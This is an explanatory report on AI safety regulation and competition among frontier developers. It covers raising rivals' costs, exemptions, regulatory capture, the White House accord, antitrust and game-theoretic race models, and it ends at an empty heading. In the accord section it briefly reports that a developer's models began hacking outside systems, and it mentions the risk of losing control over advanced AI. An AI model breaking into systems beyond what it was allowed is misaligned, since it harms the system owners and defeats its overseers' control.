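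Raising rivals' costs is cheaper for a large firm than a price war, in which it loses money now in the hope of recovering it once its rivals are gone. Salop and Scheffman cited mandatory product standards as a strategy that might exclude rivals at almost no cost to the dominant firm.

A firm that already meets a standard is in this position. California's SB 53 mostly formalised what Anthropic already did, so in Salop and Scheffman's terms it would raise the costs of any rival that did less and leave Anthropic's almost unchanged. But a common rule is supposed to remove the competitive cost of safety in the same way, so a rise in rivals' costs doesn't show whether the rule is fair. That depends on why their costs were lower. A rival that saved money by skipping a necessary test was leaving other people to bear the risk, and it has a weak claim to keep that advantage. The claim is much stronger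 if the rival was already safe and now has to pay for a report nobody needs.

Fixed costs do not directly change the cost of serving one more customer, but they matter when they determine whether a firm stays in the market. *Raising Rivals’ Fixed Costs* (Hviid and Olczak, 2015) showed that a firm can gain by raising everyone's fixed costs, even if its own rise as much as its rivals' or more.

A standard model of competition shows how a costly rule can benefit the firms that survive it. Suppose three identical firms each earn $90 million a year before fixed costs of $60 million, leaving $30 million in profit. If one left, the other two would each earn $160 million before fixed costs, because they would split the market two ways and compete less fiercely. If a rule added slightly more than $30 million to each firm's fixed costs, all three would lose money and one would leave. The two survivors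 would then each make almost $70 million, more than twice their original profit, while customers would pay higher prices. A surviving firm that had lobbied for the rule would come out ahead even if its own fixed costs rose by $60 million, about twice as much as its rivals' did, because it would still make $40 million.

A firm that lobbies for a rule to drive out rivals must be confident that it will stay in business under that rule. If no rival leaves the market, the firm has only made itself poorer. The strategy also works only against rivals that the rule covers, which is relevant to Anthropic's defence.

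### Who gained from earlier rules

In *Predation through Regulation* (1987), Ann Bartel and Lacy Glenn Thomas separated the direct cost of American workplace-safety and environmental rules to a firm from their indirect effect, the advantage the firm gets when the same rules cost its competitors more. Competitors may pay more because they are smaller or because inspectors enforce the rules more strictly against them. Bartel and Thomas concluded that these indirect effects were substantial and that large firms were among those that benefited.

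A rule that favours large firms can still be worth having. *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (Conversable Economist, 2022) describes the economist Sam Peltzman's milder version of Stigler's theory, which allows for this. Drug companies in the United States must prove that new medicines are safe and effective, and established firms can bear the expense far more easily than small innovators. The Dodd-Frank banking reforms of 2010 aimed to make banks safer, but the cost of complying led many smaller banks to exit. In both cases, the loss of competition has to be weighed against the gain in safety.

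The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) offers more recent evidence from the technology industry. It limits how firms may use personal data, and it applies to both European companies and foreign companies that serve people in the EU. Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022), in *Privacy & market concentration*, studied its effect on the vendors that supply websites with advertising, hosting, visitor statistics and links to social media. They repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular sites in Europe, North America and elsewhere through 2018, while appearing to be a user in France, and recorded which outside vendors each site's pages contacted.

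Enforcement of the GDPR began on May 25, 2018. A week later, sites were using 15% fewer vendors, and the vendor market was 17% more concentrated, meaning that the largest vendors had a greater share of the remaining business. Google and Facebook drove the increase in concentration. In advertising, vendor use fell by 24% and concentration rose by about 25%.

Sacks's argument leaves out one way that small vendors lost ground here. Their customers, the websites, decided which vendors to drop and tended to keep the largest. Johnson and colleagues suggest that a large vendor may have offered a better product or seemed legally safer. Similarly, a hospital that could be fined for using an AI model that broke the rules might prefer a famous developer to a start-up with equally good safeguards. Exempting the start-up would not help it much with such a customer, and might even make the customer more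 nervous.

The effect was mostly short-lived. By the end of 2018, vendor use and concentration had both returned to their earlier levels overall. Advertising was the exception, with use still 6% lower and concentration 6% higher. The market could have recovered from the shock of the law. But regulators issued no fines in this industry until the end of 2020, so websites may have gone back to their old vendors after seeing that nobody was penalised. The market was also growing before the law took effect, and Johnson and colleagues had no clean comparison group for the later months, so they put more weight on the first week. Their study shows that even a lightly enforced uniform rule can favour the largest firms, at least briefly. It doesn't show what a strictly enforced rule would do over several years. Nor does it show whether prices rose, because Johnson and colleagues did not observe prices.

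### Thresholds and exemptions

The obvious reply to Sacks is to exempt small firms, as most of the developers' proposals do. Amodei wrote on X in August 2026 that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller competitors an advantage. He said that many of the regulations it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low training spending, or covered only the most advanced models. California's legislators had narrowed SB 53 to large developers shortly before Anthropic endorsed it. Amodei told the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition or even be accused of it.

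Hviid and Olczak's result shows that a large firm can gain from a rule that costs it more than its rivals if the rule also drives a rival out. The higher cost to Anthropic is therefore not enough to answer the objection. The exemption matters more, because firms that the rule doesn't cover don't pay to comply with it.

Compliance may also be a minor obstacle for companies trying to build frontier models from scratch. Amodei argues that AI tends to concentrate economic power anyway, because powerful models need so much computing power to train and run. A company that must spend $2 billion on computing before it can compete is unlikely to give up over another $20 million for compliance. Kahn draws a comparison with restaurants in San Francisco. The city regulates them closely, and big chains probably cope with the rules more easily, yet it has more than 3,000 restaurants. The comparison favors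 Kahn's case, because a new restaurant needs far less money than a new AI developer, but Kahn's argument that the public is better off with food safety rules does not depend on the number of restaurants.

An exemption moves the disadvantage to the firms just above the threshold. As enacted, SB 53 puts its main duties on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and earn more than $500 million a year. The table applies a similar revenue threshold to the earlier example of a rule that costs $20 million. The figures are illustrative, and complying with SB 53 probably costs much less.

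| Annual revenue | Cost as a share of revenue, no exemption | Cost as a share of revenue, firms below $500 million exempt |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 20% | 0% |
| $490 million | 4.1% | 0% |
| $510 million | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| $2 billion | 1% | 1% |
| $20 billion | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The exemption protects the smallest firm, but a firm that grows from $490 million to $510 million in revenue faces a $20 million bill for $20 million of extra revenue, so it would be better off staying small. The firms just above the threshold are also the most likely to challenge the leaders, so an exemption can protect start-ups and still shelter the largest developers from their closest competitors. Lawmakers could reduce this problem by phasing in duties, charging fees in proportion to revenue, or having the government pay for the tests.

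Exemptions also cost something in coverage, and the cost depends on how lawmakers draw the line:

- A revenue threshold misses a small company with a dangerous model. Investors can fund a very large training run before the company has earned anything.
- A threshold based on computing power or training costs misses models that reach dangerous abilities more cheaply, which becomes easier as methods improve.
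- If a rule covers only the most advanced models, a model can drop out of it because others have overtaken it. It is no less dangerous than on the day when the rule first applied.

Critics can therefore object to the same rule for opposite reasons. Sacks thinks such rules crush small developers. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's earlier bill in 2024, he criticized it for focusing only on the largest models.

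To remove the competitive cost of safety, a rule needs to cover every developer that could take customers from a careful one by being careless. A start-up far behind the frontier might not be able to do that, in which case exempting it would put little extra pressure on the leaders. A developer with a cheap model almost as good as theirs could, so the rule needs to cover it. Protecting the public requires wider coverage, since a weak competitor can still cause a serious accident.

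One compromise is to vary the duties by company size instead of exempting small firms from all of them. SB 53 requires only the biggest companies to disclose safety protocols but protects whistleblowers at AI companies of any size, as KQED reported. Protecting an employee who reports a danger is inexpensive, so there is little reason to limit that duty to large firms.

### The backers' influence and their motives

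Exemptions do not answer Gomez's objection, because the biggest developers may still have the most say in what a rule requires. They know the technology better than officials do, so officials turn to them for advice. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies rapid innovation, this gap in knowledge and the concentration of resources as reasons AI is especially prone to regulatory capture. A company can then steer a rule towards the tests it already runs without appearing to seek a favour. Regulators can also grow lenient towards the firms they oversee, which is a separate form of capture.

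When researchers first asked experts about capture in American AI policy, however, the experts mainly feared too little regulation. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues interviewed 17 experts, who worried mostly that industry influence would produce no rules, weak rules or rules that stressed some goals at the expense of others. Fifteen named agenda-setting as a channel of influence, 13 named advocacy and 10 named academic capture, in which industry gains influence over researchers. These opinions predate developers' requests for limits on their own progress, so they don't test the present accusation against Amodei. They do show that a captured lawmaker might just as well leave large firms alone. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which opposes a central government regulator for AI, likewise concedes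 that large technology firms have often exploited existing rules instead of seeking new barriers to entry.

More recently, *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,664 substantial public comments to federal agencies on 40 proposed AI rules and requests for information. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other commenters, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and law. If companies were overwhelming officials with technical material, their comments should have contained unusually many citations. The paper therefore found little support for the idea that public comments alone let industry capture regulators through information.

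The word "alone" is important because the study counts only what people submitted in public. It does not measure what persuaded officials, and it leaves out private meetings, campaign money and drafts passed to legislators. Tran and colleagues review earlier research that found businesses have had disproportionate influence on final rules in other fields.

None of this shows whether Amodei wants safety, an advantage over his rivals or both. Motives matter when officials decide how much to trust evidence from him or his critics, who have interests of their own. Cohere competes with the companies that Gomez criticised, and Sacks is a venture capitalist. But the motives of a rule's backers don't determine whether it protects the public or drives out useful competitors. Miller says his objections hold regardless of Amodei's motives.

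The details of a proposal give some indication of who would gain from it. Anthropic gave up little by supporting SB 53, so its support is consistent with either explanation. Its support for a wait before using new models in development is harder to explain as an attack on small firms, since the wait would slow Anthropic's own work. But a wait that slowed every developer could still help whichever company was ahead when it began, because the others would have less chance to overtake it.

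## Alternatives: voluntary accords, supervised industry bodies and outright limits

People who agree that competition puts careful developers at a disadvantage may still not want the law those developers are asking for. The alternatives differ mainly in who sets the terms. The companies could agree on them among themselves, an industry body could write them under a government agency's supervision, or Congress could impose them without deferring to the companies.

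### An agreement among the companies

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is the term that Trump ordered federal agencies to use for AI on the same day.) According to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up four layers of controls and audits:

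- Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as its developers intend, both in training and in use. They cover cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

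The signers also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards. The accord mentions possible later laws but creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding" and said AI companies should police themselves. Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, points out that the accord has no penalties and does not address how fast companies develop AI. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reported that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while David Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility".

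An accord has advantages over a statute. The companies did not have to wait for Congress, and they can revise their standards at the next meeting. The accord also brought in xAI. *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other* (Thomas, 2026) reports that in April xAI had been the only major frontier developer outside the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's existing safety body. Because there are so few companies at the frontier, each might keep its commitments for fear that the others would abandon theirs if it didn't.

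That fear only works if the others can see a breach. Under the accord, auditors report to the company's own board, so rivals may never learn what the auditors found. The internal layers depend on executives listening to their staff. Basu notes that on the day of the signing, the New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems.

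### Why the companies cannot simply agree to slow down

Adding a limit on speed would have been legally risky for the signers. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts treat some agreements between competitors, such as price-fixing, as illegal whatever the reason for them. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", asking whether the agreement does competition more harm than good. An agreement between developers to release their models later harms competition because customers have to wait for better products.

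Developers who agree to a delay may not be able to defend it under antitrust law by showing that it makes everybody safer. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, whose ethics code stopped members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that engineers under pressure to bid low would do dangerous work. The Court would not consider whether competition was bad for safety, because Congress had already chosen competition. AI developers who want a common rule make a similar argument, but to Congress, which can change the law. If Congress passed such a rule, companies would each be obeying a statute rather than making an agreement with one another.

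The ruling did not stop the society from holding its members to safety standards. Brookings' *With AI, we need both competition and safety* (2024) offers the society's code as a model for AI, since engineers must put public safety first and can face discipline if they do not. An agreement between developers on how to test models is therefore probably legally safer than one on when to release them.

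The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) surveyed a panel of antitrust experts in November about coordinated slowdowns. Almost none of them wanted Congress to write a special antitrust exemption. One warned of a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards "under color of safety justifications". Another cited the engineers' case and objected to letting officials weigh safety against competition, because they could then be asked to do the same for other social goals. The most common view was that existing law could handle the issue but guidance would help. The Justice Department can, for example, issue a business review letter telling companies in advance whether it is likely to challenge a plan. These are a handful of anonymous opinions, but one directly supports the case for regulation. That expert opposed an exemption, arguing that developers had already shown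 they lacked the right incentives, and wanted the government to regulate AI in advance instead.

In 2014 the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which share antitrust enforcement, set a precedent with guidance on a narrower problem. They announced that companies could generally share information about cyber threats without raising antitrust concerns, reasoning that such information is technical and very different from information about prices, output or business plans. Brookings wanted something similar for AI safety. The same reasoning would cover a warning to a rival about a dangerous flaw in a model, but not the date of a company's next release, which is a business plan.

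### What the Banks–Schiff bill would allow

In July 2026, Senators Jim Banks, a Republican, and Adam Schiff, a Democrat, introduced the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act. The bill would let competitors share information about AI security risks in good faith without breaking antitrust law, according to *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (Senator Schiff's office, 2026). It would also let them coordinate to delay or limit the deployment of high-risk models if they first gave written notice. In both cases, their only purpose would have to be dealing with the risk, and the Attorney General could ask a court to stop anyone who abused the exemption.

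The sponsors talk mostly about Chinese companies copying American models, but the bill is broader. *Sens. Banks and Schiff Introduce Bill to Help American AI Companies Combat* (2026), from Senator Banks's office, lists chemical, biological, nuclear and cyber threats and the loss of operational control over advanced AI among the risks. The bill would keep price-fixing, dividing up markets and boycotts illegal. Google, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund and a researcher at the conservative Heritage Foundation are among the bill's supporters, though they agree on little else about AI policy.

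Some legal risk would remain. The sponsors' summary from Senator Schiff's office, *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), calls the protection a "targeted affirmative defense". A defendant normally has to prove such a defence, so a company sued over an agreement would have to show that it qualified.

The bill would be less useful for slowing frontier AI development as a whole. It would permit agreements but not require any company to join one or stay in it. Its exemption for coordinated delay concerns deployment, so it might not protect an agreement to slow training or research, where Amodei's proposed limits on the rate of progress would have to apply.

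*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the industry's request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Sunny Gandhi of the advocacy group Encode AI supports the bill, partly because once companies can legally coordinate on threats, "they lose the excuse for staying silent". A sceptic could share that reason, since if Congress passed the exemption and the developers still agreed on nothing, it would be hard to keep blaming antitrust law.

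### An industry body with a government supervisor

A supervised industry body would deal with companies that stay out by making membership compulsory. In July 2026, Bloomberg reported that the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator that would vet AI models "with industry input", as Tech Policy Press' *July 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) recounts. The usual model is FINRA, the stockbrokers' regulator on which Hassabis based his plan. It is a private organization that answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency. Thomas, a student at Harvard Law School, describes how it works:

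1. Every brokerage firm must join FINRA before it can trade securities, and so must the individual brokers who work for it. FINRA has more than 3,000 member firms, and industry fees pay for its $1.3 billion budget.
2. The SEC sets conditions for FINRA's board. It currently requires a majority of the directors to be independent of the industry.
3. FINRA writes the rules on matters such as fraud, record-keeping and the protection of customers. A minor change takes effect as soon as FINRA publishes it, and the SEC then has 60 days to reverse it. A major change needs public comment and the SEC's approval first, which often takes a few months.
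4. FINRA examines its members and investigates suspected violations. It can fine a firm, make it pay customers back, suspend it or bar it from the business for good.
5. A firm that disagrees with a penalty can appeal within FINRA, then to the SEC and finally to a federal court.

Thomas wants Congress to set up the same arrangement for AI. The Frontier Model Forum would become the industry body, and companies above certain levels of computing power, revenue and research spending would have to join it. A new federal agency would have the final say over its rules and penalties. Each member company would have a seat on the board, alongside independent directors approved by the agency.

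His example is a model that scores above a set threshold on a test of biological risk. The developer would have to run further tests and submit the results before release. If the results were inadequate, the developer would have to make the model safer, or the body could block its release. If the developer released the model without finishing this process, the body could suspend it and fine the developer.

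A supervised industry body would affect the competitive cost of safety in much the same way as a law that set the tests directly. Thomas suggests that the body could even require each member to spend a minimum share of its revenue on safety. Its main advantage over a government regulator is knowledge. Much of what a regulator would need to know is confidential or known only to the developers' staff, and government salaries make it hard to hire them. An industry body could borrow staff from its members, pay market wages and update a test without waiting for Congress. Because a statute would authorise it, its members could also set joint standards without antitrust liability. Finance is one precedent, and Brookings adds another, the industry-led body that sets standards to prevent blackouts in the North American electricity grid, also under a federal agency.

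The obvious objection to a supervised industry body is that it leaves the firms in charge, and FINRA's history gives this some support. In 1994, two economists found that Nasdaq dealers rarely quoted prices in odd eighths of a dollar for many leading stocks, which kept the gap between buying and selling prices wide at investors' expense. FINRA's predecessor was responsible for policing those dealers but had not stopped them. Thomas notes that the SEC responded by requiring a more diverse board with seats for the public.

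An AI industry body would have perhaps a dozen members, each with far more influence than a typical stockbroker. If 12 companies each had a seat, the board would need at least 13 independent directors for an outside majority, and it might be hard to find enough qualified people with no ties to the developers. Thomas replies that a small membership is easier to watch. Bernie Madoff could hide a huge fraud among thousands of brokers, but the public and the agency would be watching only a handful of AI developers. He adds that technology companies already influence policy through private lobbying, so a formal process with public comment would be an improvement.

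The point about Madoff is a good one for fraud, but it is weaker when all the members want the same thing. If every developer would like to release its models sooner, they can write a weak rule in public. The agency could reject it, but to see that the rule was weak, it would need much of the expertise it relied on the industry to provide.

Some related designs make participation optional and reward it with protection from lawsuits. Under SB 813, a pending California bill, a state commission would license independent organizations to verify AI companies' safety, and companies that passed could receive this protection. Thomas objects that a voluntary scheme cannot solve the competitive problem. Whether that is true depends on how much companies fear being sued, since the protection is worth little to them if lawsuits would cost them little.

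### Making companies pay for the harm

Liability law can also be used without regulation. Because it leaves each company to choose its own precautions, lawmakers do not need to know which ones work. A careless rival would have to pay for its accidents, which would reduce the advantage of carelessness. But it might not have to pay until years after it had won the market, and liability works poorly when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its own expected loss is only $500 million. Its owners would have no financial reason to spend more than that on preventing the accident, even though prevention would be worth 20 times as much to the public. Compulsory insurance could make more money available, but probably not enough.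 Thomas points out that the entire pool of private nuclear insurers offers policies of only $500 million, and the government provides further cover above that.

### Limits that the companies do not write

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom and believes Amodei's concern is genuine. But Karpf objects to letting the AI industry shape its own regulation. He thinks Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and will change if they ever get in its way. He thinks government should decide, and cites Lina Khan, a former head of the FTC, who argues that the agency could already be much more aggressive in holding AI companies liable for harm.

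Karpf's main example is Amodei's plan for embedded evaluators. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that those supervisors are there only because the government requires it. He also asks who would pay the evaluators. By his account, Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argues that if evaluators earn that much, the money will come from people who have invested heavily in Anthropic, and if they earn a fifth of it, they will eventually apply for jobs there. He expects something like the relationship between the energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved accounts that hid Enron's losses.

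In September, Karpf was writing about the voluntary version of the plan. Amodei's November proposals would make access for evaluators a legal requirement, which answers part of the criticism but doesn't settle who pays the evaluators or where they hope to work next. In *Why AI safety requires more than industry self-regulation*, Wheeler (2026), a former chair of the US Federal Communications Commission, shares Karpf's concern that developers need outside pressure to make decisions in the public interest.

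Even a regulator with no ties to the industry might not stop developers from racing if it enforced only a minimum standard. Suppose every developer must test a new model for three months before release. A company that finishes training in June can release its model in September, while a rival that finishes in July must wait until October. The first company is still a month ahead, so both have as much reason as before to finish training early. They can still gain time by putting more computing power into research, though no longer by skipping tests. Gan, an economist who has modelled the race, criticises the accord on these grounds, arguing that audits can reduce risk but that each developer still gains just as much from speeding up.

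The most direct way to end a race to build a technology is to ban the technology. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which has not become law. According to Reason magazine's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain listed "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence.

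A ban would spare officials from judging whether a company's safeguards were good enough for a superintelligent system, which nobody has ever built. It would also reassure a careful American developer that no American rival could lawfully build one first. Both advantages depend on a clear definition of what the law forbids. If a ban covered only superintelligence, a company might learn that it had broken the law only afterwards, which is a good reason to include precursors. But a longer list of precursors catches more ordinary products, which is the complaint in Reason's headline. In November, Casar called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress. A ban would also do the most harm of any of these remedies if its sponsors have overestimated the danger, because people would lose the benefits of the systems that nobody was allowed to build.

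### The facts in dispute

Relying on the accord alone means trusting a few companies to keep burdensome promises when nobody can punish them for breaking them. The developers who ask for a law believe the companies will not keep them. Anthropic's withdrawal of its promise to pause is evidence for the developers' view, though the accord is only two months old and may not yet have required much of its signers.

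Supporters of an industry body and supporters of a government regulator disagree about whether a government agency could hire enough people who understand frontier models. If it could, there would be little reason to give companies seats on a board. Karpf's position also requires that the industry's influence on the rules does more damage than officials' ignorance would. Liability can replace rules only if a company or its insurers could cover the worst plausible accident, and they could not if the developers' own warnings about catastrophe are right.

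The case for a ban or a strict pace limit rests on the claim that adequate safeguards for much more capable systems do not yet exist. A minimum standard would be enough if such safeguards existed and companies left them out only for fear of falling behind. Without them, the systems would still be dangerous even if every company met the standard. Some developers have moved closer to the ban's supporters on this question, since they now ask for pace limits as well as tests.

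## What formal models say about when a common rule removes the pressure

A common rule will stop developers from cutting safety only if they no longer benefit from cutting it. That depends on how much of a lead a firm gains by cutting safety, how likely a regulator is to catch it, and what else firms can do to get ahead. Researchers have worked out these conditions with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. Nobody has measured these quantities for AI, so the models are more useful for identifying which facts matter than for predicting what will happen.

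### A game with two firms

Suppose two firms can each build a model carefully or fast. The table gives invented profits in millions of dollars, with firm A's first.

| | B is careful | B is fast |
|---|---|---|
| **A is careful** | 50, 50 | 10, 80 |
| **A is fast** | 80, 10 | 30, 30 |

If B is careful, A earns 80 by being fast and 50 by being careful. If B is fast, A earns 30 by being fast and 10 by being careful. B faces the same payoffs, so each firm does better by being fast whatever the other does. Both end up earning 30, although they would earn 50 each if both were careful. A pledge to be careful would not help, because each firm would still earn 30 more by breaking it if the other kept it.

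Now suppose that a law punishes firms for being fast, with an expected penalty of 40. Being fast against a careful rival now earns 40, which is less than the 50 a firm would earn by being careful. Against a fast rival, a fast firm loses 10, when being careful would earn 10. Both firms therefore choose to be careful, neither pays a fine, and each earns 20 more than it did without the law. Any expected penalty above 30 has this effect, because a firm gains 30 by being the only fast one.

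The expected penalty is the fine multiplied by the chance of having to pay it. If the regulator catches one violation in four, the fine must exceed 120 to make both firms careful. A fine of 60 costs a fast firm only 15 on average, so both firms stay fast and the uniform rule does not improve safety. A fine of 100 costs 25 on average, which leaves a fast firm with 55 against a careful rival and 5 against a fast one. Being fast is then the better choice only if the other firm is careful, so one firm obeys the rule and the other breaks it.

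A fine of more than 120 may be hard to collect from a firm that earned 80 by breaking the rule. A regulator that examines every model before release and can block it has an easier task, because it can stop the firm from earning the 80.

The result is different if the law binds only firm A. An expected penalty of 40 makes A careful, but B stays fast, so A's profit falls from 30 to 10 and B's rises from 30 to 80. The public may gain something from having one careful firm instead of none, but the law puts A at the disadvantage that a common rule is supposed to remove.

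### Why a narrow lead makes the winner less safe

Real firms can take more or fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score builds the first powerful AI. The winner's safety level is also the chance that the AI works as intended. Otherwise there is a disaster, which is worth 0 to everyone.

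Winning without a disaster is worth 1. The value of losing to a rival depends on what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. It runs from 0, for a team that does not care who wins, to 1, for a team that thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. If the teams know one another's capabilities, the most capable team wins, and its safety level is:

winner's safety = lead over the second team ÷ enmity (up to a maximum of 1)

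With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5, the winner's safety is 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. If the leader chose a higher level of safety, the second team would have a reason to cut its own safety and win. For example, if the leader chose 0.6, the second team could win by cutting to just under 0.4. Winning would be worth almost 0.4, while losing would be worth 0.3, half of the leader's 0.6, so it would cut. When the leader chooses 0.4, the second team has to cut to 0.2 to win. Losing is also worth 0.2, so it gains nothing by cutting.

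Armstrong and colleagues did not include a regulator, but one is easy to add. If every team must have a safety level of at least 0.5, the leader in the example can raise its own level to 0.7, because the second team could overtake it only by going below the legal minimum. The winner is therefore safer than the rule requires. A minimum of 0.1 would have no effect, because neither team wants to go that low.

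A government could also reduce the prize for winning without setting safety levels. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) models a promise by developers to donate a large share of any extremely large profits to good causes. The promise narrows the gap between winning and losing, which has the same effect as lower enmity. If firms valued the donations as highly as their own profits, giving away half would reduce enmity in the example from 0.5 to 0.25 and double the winner's safety to 0.8. The improvement is smaller if firms care little about the causes. Bova and colleagues treat the promise as voluntary and suggest that it take effect only if every competitor signs.

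Both papers assume a race with a finish line. Askell and colleagues thought the case for a finish line was speculative, and that AI companies might instead keep competing to stay ahead. A company in such a contest still has a reason to hurry, especially if its rivals are close, but losing one round would not be final.

### When sanctions help and when they over-regulate

A penalty does harm if the risk it discourages was worth taking. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models developers who either follow safety precautions or skip them. Skipping them saves money and makes a developer faster by a factor *s*, but carries a probability *p* of a setback that wipes out its gains. Developers tend to copy whichever approach is earning more.

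In a short race for a large prize, developers who all skip precautions reach the prize *s* times as fast but lose it with probability *p*. Skipping therefore makes them worse off as a group, on average, when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, or equivalently when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*.

Developers become careful on their own only at a higher level of risk, when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). The 3 comes from how the prize is divided. A careful developer gets half the prize against another careful one and nothing against one that skips safety measures. A developer that skips them gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against another that skips them. Added across the two kinds of rival, its share is three times the careful developer's.

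If skipping precautions makes a developer 50% faster, the thresholds are about 33% and 78%:

- Below 33%, developers skip precautions and are better off for it. A sanction would slow down useful work.
- Between 33% and 78%, they would all be better off being careful, but they skip precautions anyway. This is where a sanction helps.
- Above 78%, the danger to themselves is enough to make them careful, so a sanction adds nothing.

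These results do not apply directly to catastrophic risk. Under the thresholds above, a 10% chance of a catastrophe would count as a risk worth taking, because Han and colleagues measure welfare by what the developers earn, and a developer that has a setback loses only its gains. They found similar results when a setback also hurt other developers in the race, but counting harm to the public would lower the first threshold, perhaps by a lot.

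A regulator would also need to know *p* and *s* to tell whether a sanction was justified. Han, Lenaerts and colleagues (2021), in *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development*, looked for a way around this by letting developers decide whether to sign a binding agreement to be careful, and punishing only those who signed and then broke it. Either the other signer or an outside institution could punish the offender by slowing its development. Most of the signers were careful only if their rival signed too. The scheme produced more careful behaviour in the middle range of risk than punishment alone did, and it left developers in low-risk races free to hurry.

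Joining the agreement is voluntary, but signatories that break it face penalties, unlike under the White House accord. A developer that wants to take risks can still refuse to sign. That is reasonable if it risks only its own money, but it leaves everyone else poorly protected.

### Safety requirements compared with pace limits

In these models, a developer gets ahead by skipping precautions, so a rule requiring them addresses the problem directly. In Gan's model, developers can also get ahead by putting more computing power into research, and this makes a safety requirement much less effective.

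In Gan's model, three developers divide their computing power between serving customers, safety research and capability research. Gan fixes the safety share at 5% and lets each developer choose how much to devote to capability research. The race runs from the first AI that can automate machine learning engineering to the first that surpasses human scientists in every field. Safety knowledge builds up month by month and makes every later model less dangerous. A slower developer therefore reaches each level of capability knowing more about safety, although it also spends longer at each level.

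Finishing early improves a developer's chance of winning a commercial prize, which Gan assumes is half of the total value at stake. A developer a year ahead of two level rivals wins it 55% of the time, compared with one third if all three are level. A catastrophe at any developer, meaning a disastrous failure or a loss of control over AI, would destroy the value of all three. But each developer considers only its own loss when it decides how fast to go.

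Gan calculates how much safer a month's delay must make the industry before a developer accepts it. He measures risk as cumulative hazard, a running total in which 0.12 means roughly an 11% chance of catastrophe. A racing developer accepts the delay only if it lowers this total by about 0.083. The three developers acting together would accept a reduction of 0.0025, just enough to offset the cost of waiting a month for their profits. The racing developer requires more because it ignores its rivals' losses, which adds 0.005, and because it is competing for the prize, which adds the remaining 0.075.

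In the main version of the model, racing developers put 50% of their computing power into capability research and finish in 18 months. Under a common rule set to maximise their joint profits, they put in 0.06% and finish in 69 months. The table compares the chance of a catastrophe under different rules.

| Rule for all three developers | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| None | 75% |
| At least 25% of computing power on safety | 53.6% |
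| Coordinated pace, with a delay of at most 12 months | 47% |
| Coordinated pace, with no limit on the delay | 5.8% |
| Coordinated pace and 25% on safety | 4.1% |

Multiplying safety spending by five reduces the risk by less than a third if developers still choose their own pace. Combining the same spending with a coordinated pace lowers the risk to 4.1%, but nearly all of that reduction comes from the pace, which lowers it to 5.8% by itself.

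The safety requirement does so little partly because developers respond by racing harder. They raise the share of computing power for capability research from 50% to 75%, which leaves none for customers. This is unrealistic, because a real company that stopped serving customers would soon run out of money, but Gan leaves customer revenue out of the developers' payoffs. The requirement would still do little if developers kept capability research at 50%, since Gan's figures for faster safety learning imply that the risk would be roughly 46%.

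In the model, a coordinated pace with no limit on delay nearly halts capability research for more than five years, and few of the developers' own proposals come close to that. If the rule can delay the finish by no more than a year, the risk is 47%, only slightly lower than the 53.6% under the safety requirement. So the model supports a long slowdown much more strongly than it supports pace limits in general.

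### What drives the race in Gan's model

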